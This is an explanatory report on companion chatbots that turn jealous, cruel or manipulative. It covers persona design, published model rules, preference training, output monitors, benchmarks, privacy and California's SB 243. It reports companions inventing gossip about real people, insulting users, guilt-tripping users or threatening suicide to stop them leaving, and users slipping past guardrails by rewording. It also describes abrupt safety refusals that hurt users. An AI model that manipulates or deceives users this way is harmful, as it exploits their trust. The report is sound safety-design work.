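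The jealousy most likely comes mainly from fiction, while commercial incentives affect how widely it spreads and how hard companies try to remove it. There is very little direct evidence for the stronger claim that companies have trained or instructed chatbots to start quarrels.

### What company records could show

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the clingy goodbyes come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. They also don't know whether designers are aware of how common these goodbyes are. Companies have records they could use to find out.

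| Explanation | What to examine | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | System prompts, training examples and product plans | Instructions to act jealous or resist goodbyes |
| Training on user data | Saved versions of the model from before and during this training, tested with the same personas | Jealous replies become more common as training continues |
| Pricing | Chat logs and purchases around the free message limit | Purchases rise sharply after quarrels |
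| Fiction | The model before any training on user data, tested with the same personas | Jealous replies are already as common as in the finished product |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The pricing records would also need a closer look, because a rise in purchases shows only that the company profits from quarrels. If quarrels became more frequent just before the message limit, and the software gave the model the number of messages left, the limit would be a plausible cause.

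To test whether jealous replies make money, a company could remove them for a random half of the users who never asked for them, then compare the two groups' message counts that week and subscriptions six months later. If removing the replies reduced messages but kept more people subscribed, the replies had been increasing engagement while reducing subscription revenue. Internal reports would show whether managers already knew this and what they did about it.

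Outsiders could test some of this by giving the same persona to a commercial app and an open model, then sending both the same messages. They could also compare free accounts with paid ones. If Daniel started more quarrels on a free account, fiction alone would be a poor explanation, unless the company also used a different model for people who don't pay.

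## Safeguards in the settings and in the replies

A chatbot's maker can try to prevent jealous replies when the user writes the persona, when the model answers, when the software saves a memory and when the user wants to leave. The evidence for most of these safeguards is indirect. Researchers have tested a few of them on models, usually with made-up conversations. Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave a safeguard to some users of companion chatbots and not to others, then followed both groups for weeks.

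### Before the first message

The user who described her boyfriend persona, Daniel, as "sarcastic" and "protective" couldn't know which other traits those words would produce. When she types "protective", the set-up page could warn her that such characters sometimes question users about where they've been, and suggest "supportive" instead. The maker would need to base these warnings on tests of its own model, because the same word can have very different effects on another one.

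Sample replies would be more informative. The software could send the new persona some ordinary messages, such as "I'm going out with some people from work", and show the user its replies before she saves the persona. But if one reply in a hundred contains an accusation, she would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Few users would read that many, so a second model would have to pick out the harshest replies and show them next to some typical ones.

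Chen and Hiniker describe similar warnings on other services. Facebook is testing an alert that appears before someone accepts a friend request from a suspicious account, and the dating app Bumble blurs nude images so that the recipient can choose whether to look. Chen and Hiniker don't report how well these features work. A preview might have helped the woman they interviewed who mistook a cruel character from a book for a gentleman. But some people enjoy discovering a companion's personality by talking to it, so previews could be standard for characters written by strangers and optional for personas that users write themselves.

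The set-up page could also have separate fields for style, such as how dry Daniel's jokes are, and conduct, such as whether he comments on the user's clothes or asks who she was with. If both go into one persona text box, a user who wants a sharper tone may get a character who is harsher in every respect. With separate fields, she could ask for as much sarcasm as she likes and still rule out interrogations.

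Some people already set such limits by hand. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same interviews as *Large Language Lovers*, describes people who added rules to their custom instructions after a companion behaved in unexpected or hurtful ways. Others preferred to negotiate with the companion. One refused to use jailbreaks, prompts that get around a maker's restrictions, because "to me, that's like trying to hack it". Ready-made limits would suit people who feel uneasy about giving a partner orders. But the limits have to work, unlike Replika's "brother" option, which didn't stop sexual advances.

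Published characters need testing before other users can chat with them. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze tested Replika with simulated users in 25 high-risk situations, and a platform could run similar tests on each new character. To catch jealous replies, the tests would also need everyday situations, such as a user mentioning a party.

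A model's general safety record is a poor substitute for such tests. In *CompanionSafe*, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate of ten models, at 3.8%, but it failed in 27% of the conversations that pressed for infidelity. Some users may want a story about cheating, so a failed test is a better reason to label a character than to ban it. Running 100 test conversations on each of two million characters would take 200 million conversations, and a new model could make the results out of date, so a platform would probably have to start with its most popular characters.

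### A revised Daniel

This is how Daniel's settings might look with these measures in place.

| Setting | Original | Revised | What the change is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Boyfriend of two years who can't stand the user's flatmate, Kate | Fictional boyfriend of two years. Has never met Kate, who is a real person. Can't stand Gareth, his own made-up former flatmate | Gossip about Kate |
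| Style | Sarcastic, protective | Dry and affectionate. Jokes about situations and about himself | Contempt |
| Conduct | Nothing | Pleased when she sees friends. Admits when he doesn't know something | Interrogations, accusations and invented claims |
| Example dialogue | The burnt dinner | The burnt dinner, plus an exchange in which she goes out and he wishes her a good night. The software always includes both | A shift towards a jealous character as the chat gets longer |
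| Memory | An argument with Kate over the rent | "On 3 March, the user said that she and Kate had argued over the rent" | Treating an old quarrel as a current one |
| Proactive messages | Allowed | At most one a day, with no remarks about her absence | Reproaches |

The user keeps her sarcastic boyfriend and his grudge, but the grudge is now against an invented person. Few people would think of all this on their own, so the maker should supply most of it as defaults. Code can guarantee only the limit of one message a day and the permanent example dialogue. The rest depends on how well the model follows the text, which would need testing.

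### Rules that outrank the persona

Even a carefully written persona can produce a cruel reply, so makers also need rules that apply whatever a user or a character's creator has written. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and its goals include preventing serious harm to users. One of its rules is "Don't engage in abuse", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document and describes a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17.

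Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to support people emotionally while caring that they have other sources of support, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It doesn't want Claude to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people. But it also considers it a fault if Claude refuses to engage with fiction, adds needless warnings, or gives someone a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them. By that standard, a maker that limits Daniel's sarcasm should tell the user.

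thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes another of Anthropic's rules, that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona". This doesn't go far enough for a companion, because a user can know that Daniel is an AI and still believe what he says about Kate. Micky Small knew she was talking to ChatGPT when she went to the beach to meet her soulmate. A companion also needs a rule against insisting, when the user sincerely asks, that an invented claim about real life is true.

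Published rules show what a company intends, but a model may not follow them. In Chen's experiment, an instruction not to claim a past nearly eliminated invented life stories, which is the best sign that such a rule can work. OpenAI also says it doesn't optimise its models for revenue or for time spent using them that doesn't benefit the user, but outsiders can't easily check this.

### Stepping out of character

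A user's objection may achieve nothing if the model treats it as part of the story and replies in character, as in these two cases. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion made every topic sexual. When she complained, he said that sexuality was part of his nature. Another told her companion to stop after he said she looked "delicious", and he apologised but then started again.

The simplest remedy is a pause button implemented in code, so that it doesn't depend on the model. The model also needs an instruction to drop the character if the user seems distressed, keeps objecting, sincerely asks whether a claim is true or plans to act on one. The message can be short: "I'm pausing the story. I'm an AI, I don't know what Kate has said, and I made that up." The software should remove the false claim from the prompt and memory before the story continues, or the claim may return, as it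 did after Small's chatbot apologised.

A second model could help decide when to interrupt. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested a supervisor called SHIELD, which reads an exchange and adds a warning if the reply is, for example, manipulative or likely to isolate the user. They sent 100 synthetic messages to five models, and a clinician on the team judged 64 of the 498 usable replies to be concerning. SHIELD caught 38 of these, which reduced concerning replies without a warning from 12.9% to 5.2% of the total. It also flagged 22 acceptable replies, so more than a third of its warnings were mistaken.

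That share would probably be higher in ordinary chats, where fewer replies are concerning. A shorter set of instructions roughly halved the false alarms, but 9% of all replies were concerning and went unflagged. No users took part in the study, so it can't show whether the warnings would help people or just annoy them.

Interruptions also break the mood, though users may be able to restore it. Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed used "anchor words" (phrases or shared references) that helped bring back a companion's personality after an update. A maker could let users choose a phrase that restarts the story after a pause.

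### Asking instead of asserting

Suppose the user tells the original Daniel that she's going to a party with Kate, and he replies: "Kate again? She tells everyone you're a nightmare to live with, and you'd still rather be with her than me. You're pathetic."

| Part of the reply | What it is based on | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "Kate again?" | The user's message | Nothing |
| "She tells everyone you're a nightmare to live with" | Only something Daniel made up earlier | Remove it, or ask how things are with Kate |
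| "You'd still rather be with her than me" | Nothing the user said | Wish her a good evening |
| "You're pathetic" | Nothing she did or asked for | Make a joke about the situation instead |

A better reply would be: "Kate again? If she offers to do the washing-up, film it, because nobody will believe you. Did you two ever sort out the rent? Have a good night." The joke is still at Kate's expense, but it relies on something the user told him. He asks about the rent instead of guessing about the friendship, and he doesn't make the user feel guilty for going out.

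To produce such replies reliably, the software could make the model identify a source before it states anything about a real person. Without a source, the model would have to reply with a question or a statement that it lacks the information. It would also need information about who is real, which is why the revised settings label Kate. Checking for a source would make replies slower and more expensive.

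It could also make companions tiresome. Chen and Hiniker found that companions already ended nearly every exchange with a question, which they regard as a way to keep people talking. Replying "No idea" is often better than asking another question.

A ban on all invention would remove something people value. One autistic interviewee said that when he talked about his family not understanding him, his companion claimed its own family had hated it for being autistic. He felt they could relate to each other, and said the $40 he spent was worth it. A ban limited to invented claims about real people would still allow this story, because the companion's family is fictional.

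### Training models to avoid false intimacy

Makers can also retrain the model so that safe replies depend less on instructions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Being Kind Isn’t Always Being Safe* to address what they call affective hallucination, in which emotionally immersive replies mislead users into thinking they have a real connection with the model. Such replies may claim to share the user's feelings ("I know exactly how you feel"), claim to be present ("I'm here for you always") or encourage dependence ("I'll be waiting").

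The researchers took 5,500 Reddit posts from forums about conditions such as depression and ADHD and rewrote them as messages to a chatbot. They made some of them more dependent by adding lines like "You are the only one I am leaning on". They used 500 of the messages as a test, AHaBench, and the other 5,000 for training data, AHaPairs. The training worked like this:

1. Five models answer the training messages.
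2. GPT-4o rates each answer for neutrality, harmlessness and helpfulness, with extra weight on neutrality.
3. The researchers use the ratings to form pairs of answers to the same message, one preferred and one rejected.
4. They adjust a model to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

The last step is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For each pair, it tries to reduce

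loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the message, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. π is the model in training and π₀ is a copy of it from before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the part in square brackets is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training quadruples the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and *β* is 0.5, σ rises to about 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

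GPT-4o scored the answers to the 500 test messages for emotional safety, from 0 to 6. The table shows how often answers scored 2 or lower, which counted as affective hallucination. "Imitation training" means the model learned to copy good answers without comparing them to bad ones.

| Model | No extra training | A few examples in the prompt | Imitation training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 41% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
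| Mistral-7B | 74% | 41% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 9% | 19% | 2% |

GPT-4o helped choose the preferred answers and also marked the test, so the models could have just learned to give answers that GPT-4o rates highly. But two psychiatrists who hadn't helped build the test rated a sample of LLaMA's answers and found almost the same improvement, from 46% to 2%. Two other judge models gave similar results. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than two percentage points.

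Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the models could still play a convincing character, and there is reason to doubt that they could. When the researchers gave neutrality no extra weight, LLaMA's rate after training was 17% instead of 0%. So much of the benefit seems to come from rewarding emotional distance, which many companion users would dislike. When a user begs the chatbot not to go anywhere, the model answer begins "While I cannot replace real-life support" and asks if they have considered contacting someone they trust.

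AHaBench also doesn't directly test invented claims about partners. Its messages are about mental health, each calls for a single answer, and the scoring concerns the relationship between the model and the user. If a woman writes that her boyfriend has been coming home late, the reply "It is understandable that his affair has upset you" could score well because it is suitably neutral, even though nobody mentioned an affair. "I'm always here for you" would score badly without making any claim about the boyfriend.

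The training method could still be useful. Researchers could write pairs of replies that are equally sarcastic and in character, but in which the rejected reply makes up something about a real person and the preferred one asks or admits ignorance. Training on these pairs wouldn't reward the model for becoming less sarcastic, because sarcasm wouldn't distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

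### Memory records with a source

A memory record about a real person should include who made the claim, when, and whether it was part of a story. The note "Kate tells people the user is a nightmare to live with" would become "Daniel said in character on 4 May that Kate tells people the user is a nightmare to live with. The user hasn't confirmed this." Code could then keep any claim about a real person out of the prompt if Daniel was its only source.

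Models often mislabel such notes, for instance by treating a user's silence as agreement. The software should fill in the speaker and date, because it has a record of who sent each message. Jokes and role-play are harder to detect automatically, so some false records would remain.

Users should be able to see and correct these records, though this takes work. Lee and colleagues describe people who regularly removed outdated information from their companion's memory, often with the AI's help. In some cases the companion did most of the organising, and a user who delegates the job this way may never see a false record. To keep the work manageable, the software could ask users to confirm only new claims about real people. When a user deletes a claim, the software should also remove it from the recent conversation, because Xiao and colleagues found that repairing the memory alone left some of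 the error's effect in place.

### Letting users leave

Chen and Hiniker make three recommendations based on their interviews, though these recommendations have not yet been tested. Companions should let people end the relationship, and should accept this gracefully. They should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to increase it. They should also follow the example of healthy relationships, in which partners respect boundaries, have sex only with consent and give each other space.

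The first recommendation is that a companion should never threaten suicide to keep someone from leaving, whatever its persona. This is the easiest to defend because no user loses much if a maker rules it out. When Daniel's user says goodnight, he can say "Night, have fun", and the software can send no unprompted messages until the next day. If she wants to delete him, the confirmation should come from the maker in plain text, without a speech from Daniel.

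Chen and Hiniker also treat some ordinary remarks as coaxing. One companion sent a student off to school with "I want to hear how it all went", which many loving partners would say. A warm goodbye seems fine as long as it doesn't make the user feel guilty or pressure them to stay. The advice about healthy relationships works better as a default than as a fixed rule, because some people have good reasons for wanting an unpleasant character.

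### When the safeguard does the harm

Safeguards can also hurt people. After the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5, some participants in Lee and colleagues' study described their companions as "lobotomized" or "censored", and one felt mocked for oversharing. On the Reddit forum they analysed, a third of the discussions were about model changes or ways to cope with them, and posts about the changes were much more negative than average. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) similarly describes Replika users who reported feelings of loss and betrayal after an update.

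People who post on such forums are unusually attached to their companions, and not all of them were unhappy with the change. One was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". It's also hard to separate the effect of the guardrails from that of the new model's personality. But the reports are consistent enough to show that a sudden change in a companion's behaviour can cause grief.

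Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the harm caused when a safety system cuts off an emotional conversation "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Their main example is an anonymous RedNote post by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning ended the conversation, leaving them distressed and helpless. One post can't show how common this is, and Ni and Yang present their paper as a viewpoint, not as evidence of an effect.

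The Compassionate Completion Standard is a proposed procedure for gentler refusals. The chatbot explains its limits before a crisis arises. If a message then triggers a safety rule, the chatbot slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's feelings, explains the rule in plain language and offers a choice of next steps, such as a grounding exercise or a call to a helpline. It also takes responsibility for the interruption by saying, "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Nobody has tested whether this works better than an ordinary refusal.

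One phrase Ni and Yang suggest, "Let's take this step together", conflicts with the advice from Kim and colleagues, who avoid "We are in this together" because it implies a shared relationship. A cold refusal can feel like rejection, but a very affectionate one could strengthen the attachment that makes rejection hurt. Neither team tested its wording on people in long relationships with a companion chatbot, so there is little basis for choosing between them. Telling users about the limits in advance and taking responsibility for a mistake should be fairly safe under either approach, because these steps don't require the chatbot to claim any feelings.

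Blunt safeguards may also fail to protect the people they upset. Lee and colleagues found that guardrails and updates rarely ended a relationship. One person replaced "love" with "glow" to avoid triggering the guardrails. Others moved their companion to Grok, which they liked for its lack of guardrails, though users often complained about its "frat-boy" manner. Suddenly making every companion bland could therefore drive the most attached users to a product more likely to insult them.

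Limits on conduct and factual claims are the least likely to flatten a character. Daniel can be as sarcastic as his author likes without spreading rumours about Kate or demanding to know where she's been. Measures that soften a character's tone, such as training for neutrality or keeping the model close to its usual assistant character, affect every reply and take away more of what people came for. They make more sense as defaults for teenagers or people in distress than as a rule for everyone. If a maker has to change how all its companions talk, it should tell users beforehand and let them try the new version while the old one is still available.

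## Monitoring conversations and legal duties

Even with careful settings, Daniel, the boyfriend persona, will occasionally insult the user or invent gossip about her flatmate Kate, because each reply is partly random. A company can catch some of these replies with an output classifier, a separate model that scores replies for a given kind of harm. The classifier has to distinguish contempt from joking, and it must process intimate conversations to do so. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to plan for suicidal users, but it doesn't require them to plan for chatbots that are cruel to users.

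### What a monitor needs to see

The simplest monitor checks messages against a list of rude words. It would flag Daniel for calling the user a muppet when she burns the dinner, although she configured him to tease her and laughed. It would miss "I'm sure you did your best. Not everyone is made for friendship", which contains no rude words. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of chatbots that help users manipulate other people, similarly found that harmful replies often sounded polite or caring.

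A better monitor would score each reply together with the persona text, the last few turns and the user's reactions to similar remarks.

| Daniel's reply | Word filter | What the context shows | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You muppet, not again" | Flags it | She asked for teasing and joked back last time | Do nothing |
| "Not everyone is made for friendship" | Misses it | She had just said she felt lonely | Rewrite it before she sees it |
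| "Where were you until two?" | Misses it | She has already told him twice to stop asking | Pause the story |
| "Pathetic, as usual" | Flags it | She answered "lol, rude" last time, then went quiet | Ask whether he went too far |
| "Do it, nobody would miss you" | Misses it | She has said she wants to die | Block it, show crisis contacts and alert a trained person |

A monitor needs to run once before the chatbot's reply is sent, to decide whether to send it, and again after the user answers, to assess their reaction. The user's answer can be misleading. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews called her real boyfriend a "best friend" to placate a jealous companion, and a monitor could easily have classified the exchange as friendly.

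How sure the monitor has to be depends on what it does next. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a reply is contemptuous, *h* is the harm from letting contempt through and *c* is the cost of spoiling a harmless joke. Rewriting the reply is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

If an insult is five times as bad as a spoiled joke, the monitor should rewrite any message with more than a 17% chance of being contemptuous. Sending the exchange to a human reviewer does more harm, because a stranger reads it, so the monitor should require much stronger evidence before doing so. Asking the user does little harm, but being asked "Was that too far?" every evening would soon be tiresome.

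### Checking a claim against its source

This kind of context isn't enough to catch an invented claim, because an invented claim can be worded just like a sourced one. Giskard, an AI testing company, lists as one of the main weaknesses of moderation software that it misses factual errors when it has no record of the facts to check them against.

The monitor therefore needs to search a record of what the user has said, excluding Daniel's own remarks so that it doesn't treat his gossip as evidence that the gossip is true. This is much easier if memory records name the speaker.

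Some claims would still be hard to judge. If the user has deleted the chat in which she mentioned Kate's new job, Daniel's accurate memory of it will look invented. If she has described three arguments in a week, "You two aren't getting on, then" is a fair inference, but "She's trying to drive you out" isn't, and many remarks fall in between. The check also can't show that a claim is true, because the user may be wrong about Kate.

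### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose companion chatbots send 1,000,000 replies, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) are hostile in a way the user didn't want. A classifier that catches 90% of the hostile replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise 4,500 true alarms and 19,900 false ones. Only about 18% of its flags would be right, and it would miss 500 hostile replies.

If each user receives 50 replies a day, 20,000 users generate a million replies a day. If a reviewer spent one minute on each flag, the company would need about 50 people working eight-hour days, and they would spend most of their time reading harmless private jokes. The 17% rule would narrowly justify automatic rewriting, but not suspending a companion over a single flag.

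The table shows how the result changes with the classifier and the conversations it reads. Each row again assumes a million replies.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier described above | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| It wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 4,500 | 1,990 | 69% |
| A second model reviews the flags, keeping 90% of the true ones and clearing 90% of the false ones | 4,050 | 1,990 | 67% |
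| The original classifier, where 20% of replies are hostile | 180,000 | 16,000 | 92% |

The second model helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both misread Daniel's sarcasm, the second will clear few of the false alarms.

The last row is a reason to monitor some conversations more closely than others. Liao and colleagues simulated users in a suicidal crisis and counted at least five harmful instances in 30 to 100% of conversations, depending on the companion, the user and the stage of the crisis. Where harm is that common, even a mediocre classifier is usually right. But the company first has to recognise the crisis, so it has to monitor the user's messages as well as the companion's replies.

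### How well monitors do in tests

Base rates also make test scores hard to interpret. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of harmful replies that the monitor catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier in the example would score 0.94 on a test in which half the replies were hostile, but only 0.31 on the million ordinary replies.

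Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, report a perfect result in a very small test of detecting parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a character. Claude wrote 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten were parasocial, ten had a chatbot that merely flattered the user, and ten had neither problem. Claude Opus 4.1 then reviewed each conversation message by message and voted five times at every step on whether the relationship was parasocial.

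| Votes needed to block a conversation | Parasocial conversations blocked | Flattering ones wrongly blocked | Others wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Under the strictest rule, the monitor blocked parasocial conversations after 2.2 messages on average. It blocked one at the user's first message, which called the chatbot the only source they trusted. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 conversations, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Claude also wrote the conversations it was judging, and its parasocial examples may be more obvious than real ones. The method used about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, which would be expensive for a free app.

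*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses two stages to reduce the computing needed. A small classifier screens every reply and passes suspicious ones to a large language model, which votes three times on each. The monitor checks for eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, pressing the user to stay and presenting itself as better than human company. On replies that a person had labelled, it had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76. On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the first stage reduced calls to the large model by 97.1%.

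The eight behaviours do not include hostility or making claims about the user's friends. The closest is claiming a human life story, which would cover Daniel's trip to town but not what he says Kate did there.

General-purpose filters do badly at detecting the harms that matter most here. Giskard reports that commercial moderation services caught only 10 to 50% of unsafe conversations, though they raised few false alarms. *CompanionSafe* tested several free filters on simulated companion chats, giving each filter in the table the study's own list of harms where its design allowed. The study also trained its own filter, CompanionGuard, taking two training examples from each conversation that went wrong. One stopped just before the first harmful reply and was labeled safe, while the other included that reply and was labeled unsafe. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

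| Harm | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard | CompanionGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 23 | 78 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 12 | 76 |
| Manipulation | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Disregard | 0 | 0 | 24 |

CompanionGuard was trained from Llama Guard 3, so its improvement over that model comes from the training examples. Disregard is still hard to detect, probably because a dismissive reply is harmful only after certain messages. These scores also overstate the filter's performance, since 62% of the test examples were unsafe and a model labeled them. On real Replika conversations, CompanionGuard's F1 score for telling safe from unsafe fell from 77 to 59.

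### Role-play and false alarms

Those Replika conversations come from Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*. They collected 43,851 excerpts from Reddit, selected 2,123 that at least four of six models had flagged as unsafe, and had a person label them. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of 20 models. GPT-4o was the most accurate, choosing the right category out of nine in 86% of cases, but it flagged 25% of the harmless conversations. False alarm rates across the 20 models ranged from 3% to 90%.

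The model with the lowest rate, a small version of Qwen3, chose the right category only 53% of the time, so it wasn't a better monitor overall. No model reached 80% precision for manipulation, meaning that more than a fifth of each model's manipulation labels were wrong.

The harmless conversations were unusually difficult, since several models had already misjudged them. Ordinary chats would cause fewer false alarms, but a monitor for configured companions would have to classify conversations similar to these. In one, the user and Replika were acting out a horror story about a human sacrifice, and some models flagged it as physical aggression.

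Akpinar and colleagues had the same problem testing their monitor on this collection. The large model, used alone, flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies as claims to have a body. More than three-quarters of the flagged replies contained stage directions, such as a description of a hug, so the model may have flagged role-play as literal claims. The researchers had left role-play out of their training data.

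Most of these monitors also lack the persona text, which is the best evidence of whether a user wanted an insult. A company has this text for every conversation, so it could build a better monitor than outside researchers can. It could also test the monitor on characters whose creators had asked for teasing.

### Patterns over several replies

A company could wait for several flags before doing anything drastic. Akpinar and colleagues found that risky behaviours cluster. In conversations from people with delusion-related chatbot use, a reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show a given behaviour if the previous reply had shown it. If false alarms occurred at random at a rate of 2%, two in a row would occur only 0.04% of the time, so two consecutive flags would be much stronger evidence than one.

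False alarms will follow a pattern, though, because a monitor that wrongly flags Daniel's teasing as abuse once will probably do so every night. Comparing his replies with ones the user has already approved would help, because the monitor could then give more weight to a change in tone than to the tone itself.

Waiting for a pattern also prevents needless interruptions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. Signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm to the person or their relationships appeared in only 10.5%. A company that stepped in at every sign would therefore interrupt about six conversations for each one that showed harm. The researchers recommend responding in stages, based on how the signs recur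 and combine.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, freely available models detected 12 of the 14 overreliance behaviours satisfactorily. But the researchers had excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words may not reflect how the user feels. A monitor for Daniel has to cover role-play, because that's where he says most of the things it needs to detect.

### What companion benchmarks leave out

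Companies can also test a model before release with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. For the *INTIMA* benchmark, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 messages based on Reddit posts about companionship, such as a thank-you to the chatbot for being the only one who understands. They sent each message to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 and used another model to rate the answers. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least.

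*INTIMA* has no category for hostility or invented claims. It could even reward an insult such as "I'm a program, go and find some real friends", which would count as setting a boundary because the chatbot denies being human and sends the user to other people.

Each *INTIMA* test is also a single message with no earlier conversation, so it can't measure how a user's earlier disclosures affect a model's answers. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a model play users with different topics and vulnerabilities, such as fear of abandonment, and controlled how much each user had revealed earlier. The tested models answered comparably personal messages differently after different histories, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The difference often lasted several turns after the user had gone back to small talk.

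A test that mentions a party to Daniel in a new chat may therefore not show how he would respond after a user has confided in him for weeks. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* solves a smaller part of this problem by judging each of Replika's replies against the user's previous message. Its model matched human labels for the type of reply 84% of the time. A benchmark for jealousy would also need much longer histories.

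### Reports from users and reviewers

Zhang and colleagues, who catalogued insults, control and manipulation in Replika screenshots, propose three kinds of oversight. Software should detect harm as it happens, using the conversation history and the user's situation as well as keywords. People should step in when the risk is high, for example when a user talks about suicide. Users should be able to audit the system by flagging replies and rating how helpful, appropriate or harmful they are. The researchers didn't test any of these proposals.

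They also suggest matching the remedy to the chatbot's role. If the chatbot starts the abuse, the company should look for the cause in the chatbot's training data and design. Some users suspected that "toxic users" had taught Replika to be aggressive, which an audit of the training data could confirm or rule out. If the chatbot goes along with something harmful that the user started, the company needs a monitor that recognises when the chatbot should stop agreeing.

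User reports are valuable because they show whether a remark was welcome, which no classifier can determine for certain. A thumbs-down alone isn't enough, since it could mean Daniel was cruel, boring or out of character. A report button could offer choices such as "this hurt me", "I never told you that" and "I asked you to stop". The report could include the persona text, the memory notes in the prompt and the model version, so that engineers could try to reproduce the reply.

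These reports miss some failures, however. The user will report Daniel for calling her pathetic, but if she believes his claim that Kate mocks her, she won't report it. People who feel ashamed or fear losing their companion may report nothing. A company should therefore combine reports with automatic checks and track both after each update. If complaints about jealousy doubled the week a new model arrived, the increase would be worth investigating even if most of the individual reports were ambiguous.

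### The privacy cost

Users tell companions things they wouldn't tell a friend, so monitoring can itself cause harm. The maker's software already processes every message to write a reply, so scoring messages automatically adds little intrusion. The greater risks come from keeping the scores and letting employees read the chats. Even without the text, a log showing that a companion has shamed someone 14 times this month reveals a lot about her relationship.

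Akpinar and colleagues advise companies to score only the chatbot's replies, encrypt the results, restrict access to them, and delete them as soon as possible. They also suggest testing monitors on synthetic or previously collected conversations instead of having staff read live ones. They warn that the scores are not evidence that any particular user has been harmed, and that companies shouldn't use them to judge individuals.

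Scoring only the replies protects users' privacy less than it seems to, because replies repeat what users say. A reply like "I'm sorry he hit you again" reveals the abuse even if the monitor never sees the user's message. The monitor also couldn't detect invented claims, because it has to compare Daniel's gossip with what the user told him.

The company could avoid this by running the comparison on the user's own device, or inside the system that already stores her messages, and recording only whether the claim had a source. Nguyen and colleagues protected their donated conversations in a similar way, by running all their models locally. Human reviewers could see an exchange only if the user sent it to them, except in emergencies, and the company would explain that exception in advance. Far fewer people would read her chats, but the company would find it harder to tell how often its monitor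 was wrong.

### What California requires

California's governor approved SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) in October 2025. The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. A general-purpose chatbot playing Daniel could well meet the definition, though a court would have to decide.

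Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

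| What the companion does | Does SB 243 address it? |
|---|---|
| Calls an adult user pathetic | No |
| Says that Kate mocks the user behind her back | No |
| Convinces the user that it is a real person | Yes, the operator has to display a notice |
| Threatens to kill itself if the user leaves | Probably, since the protocol has to prevent suicide content |
| Praises a user's plan to starve herself | Possibly, as self-harm content |
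| Tells a known minor to do something sexually explicit | Yes |

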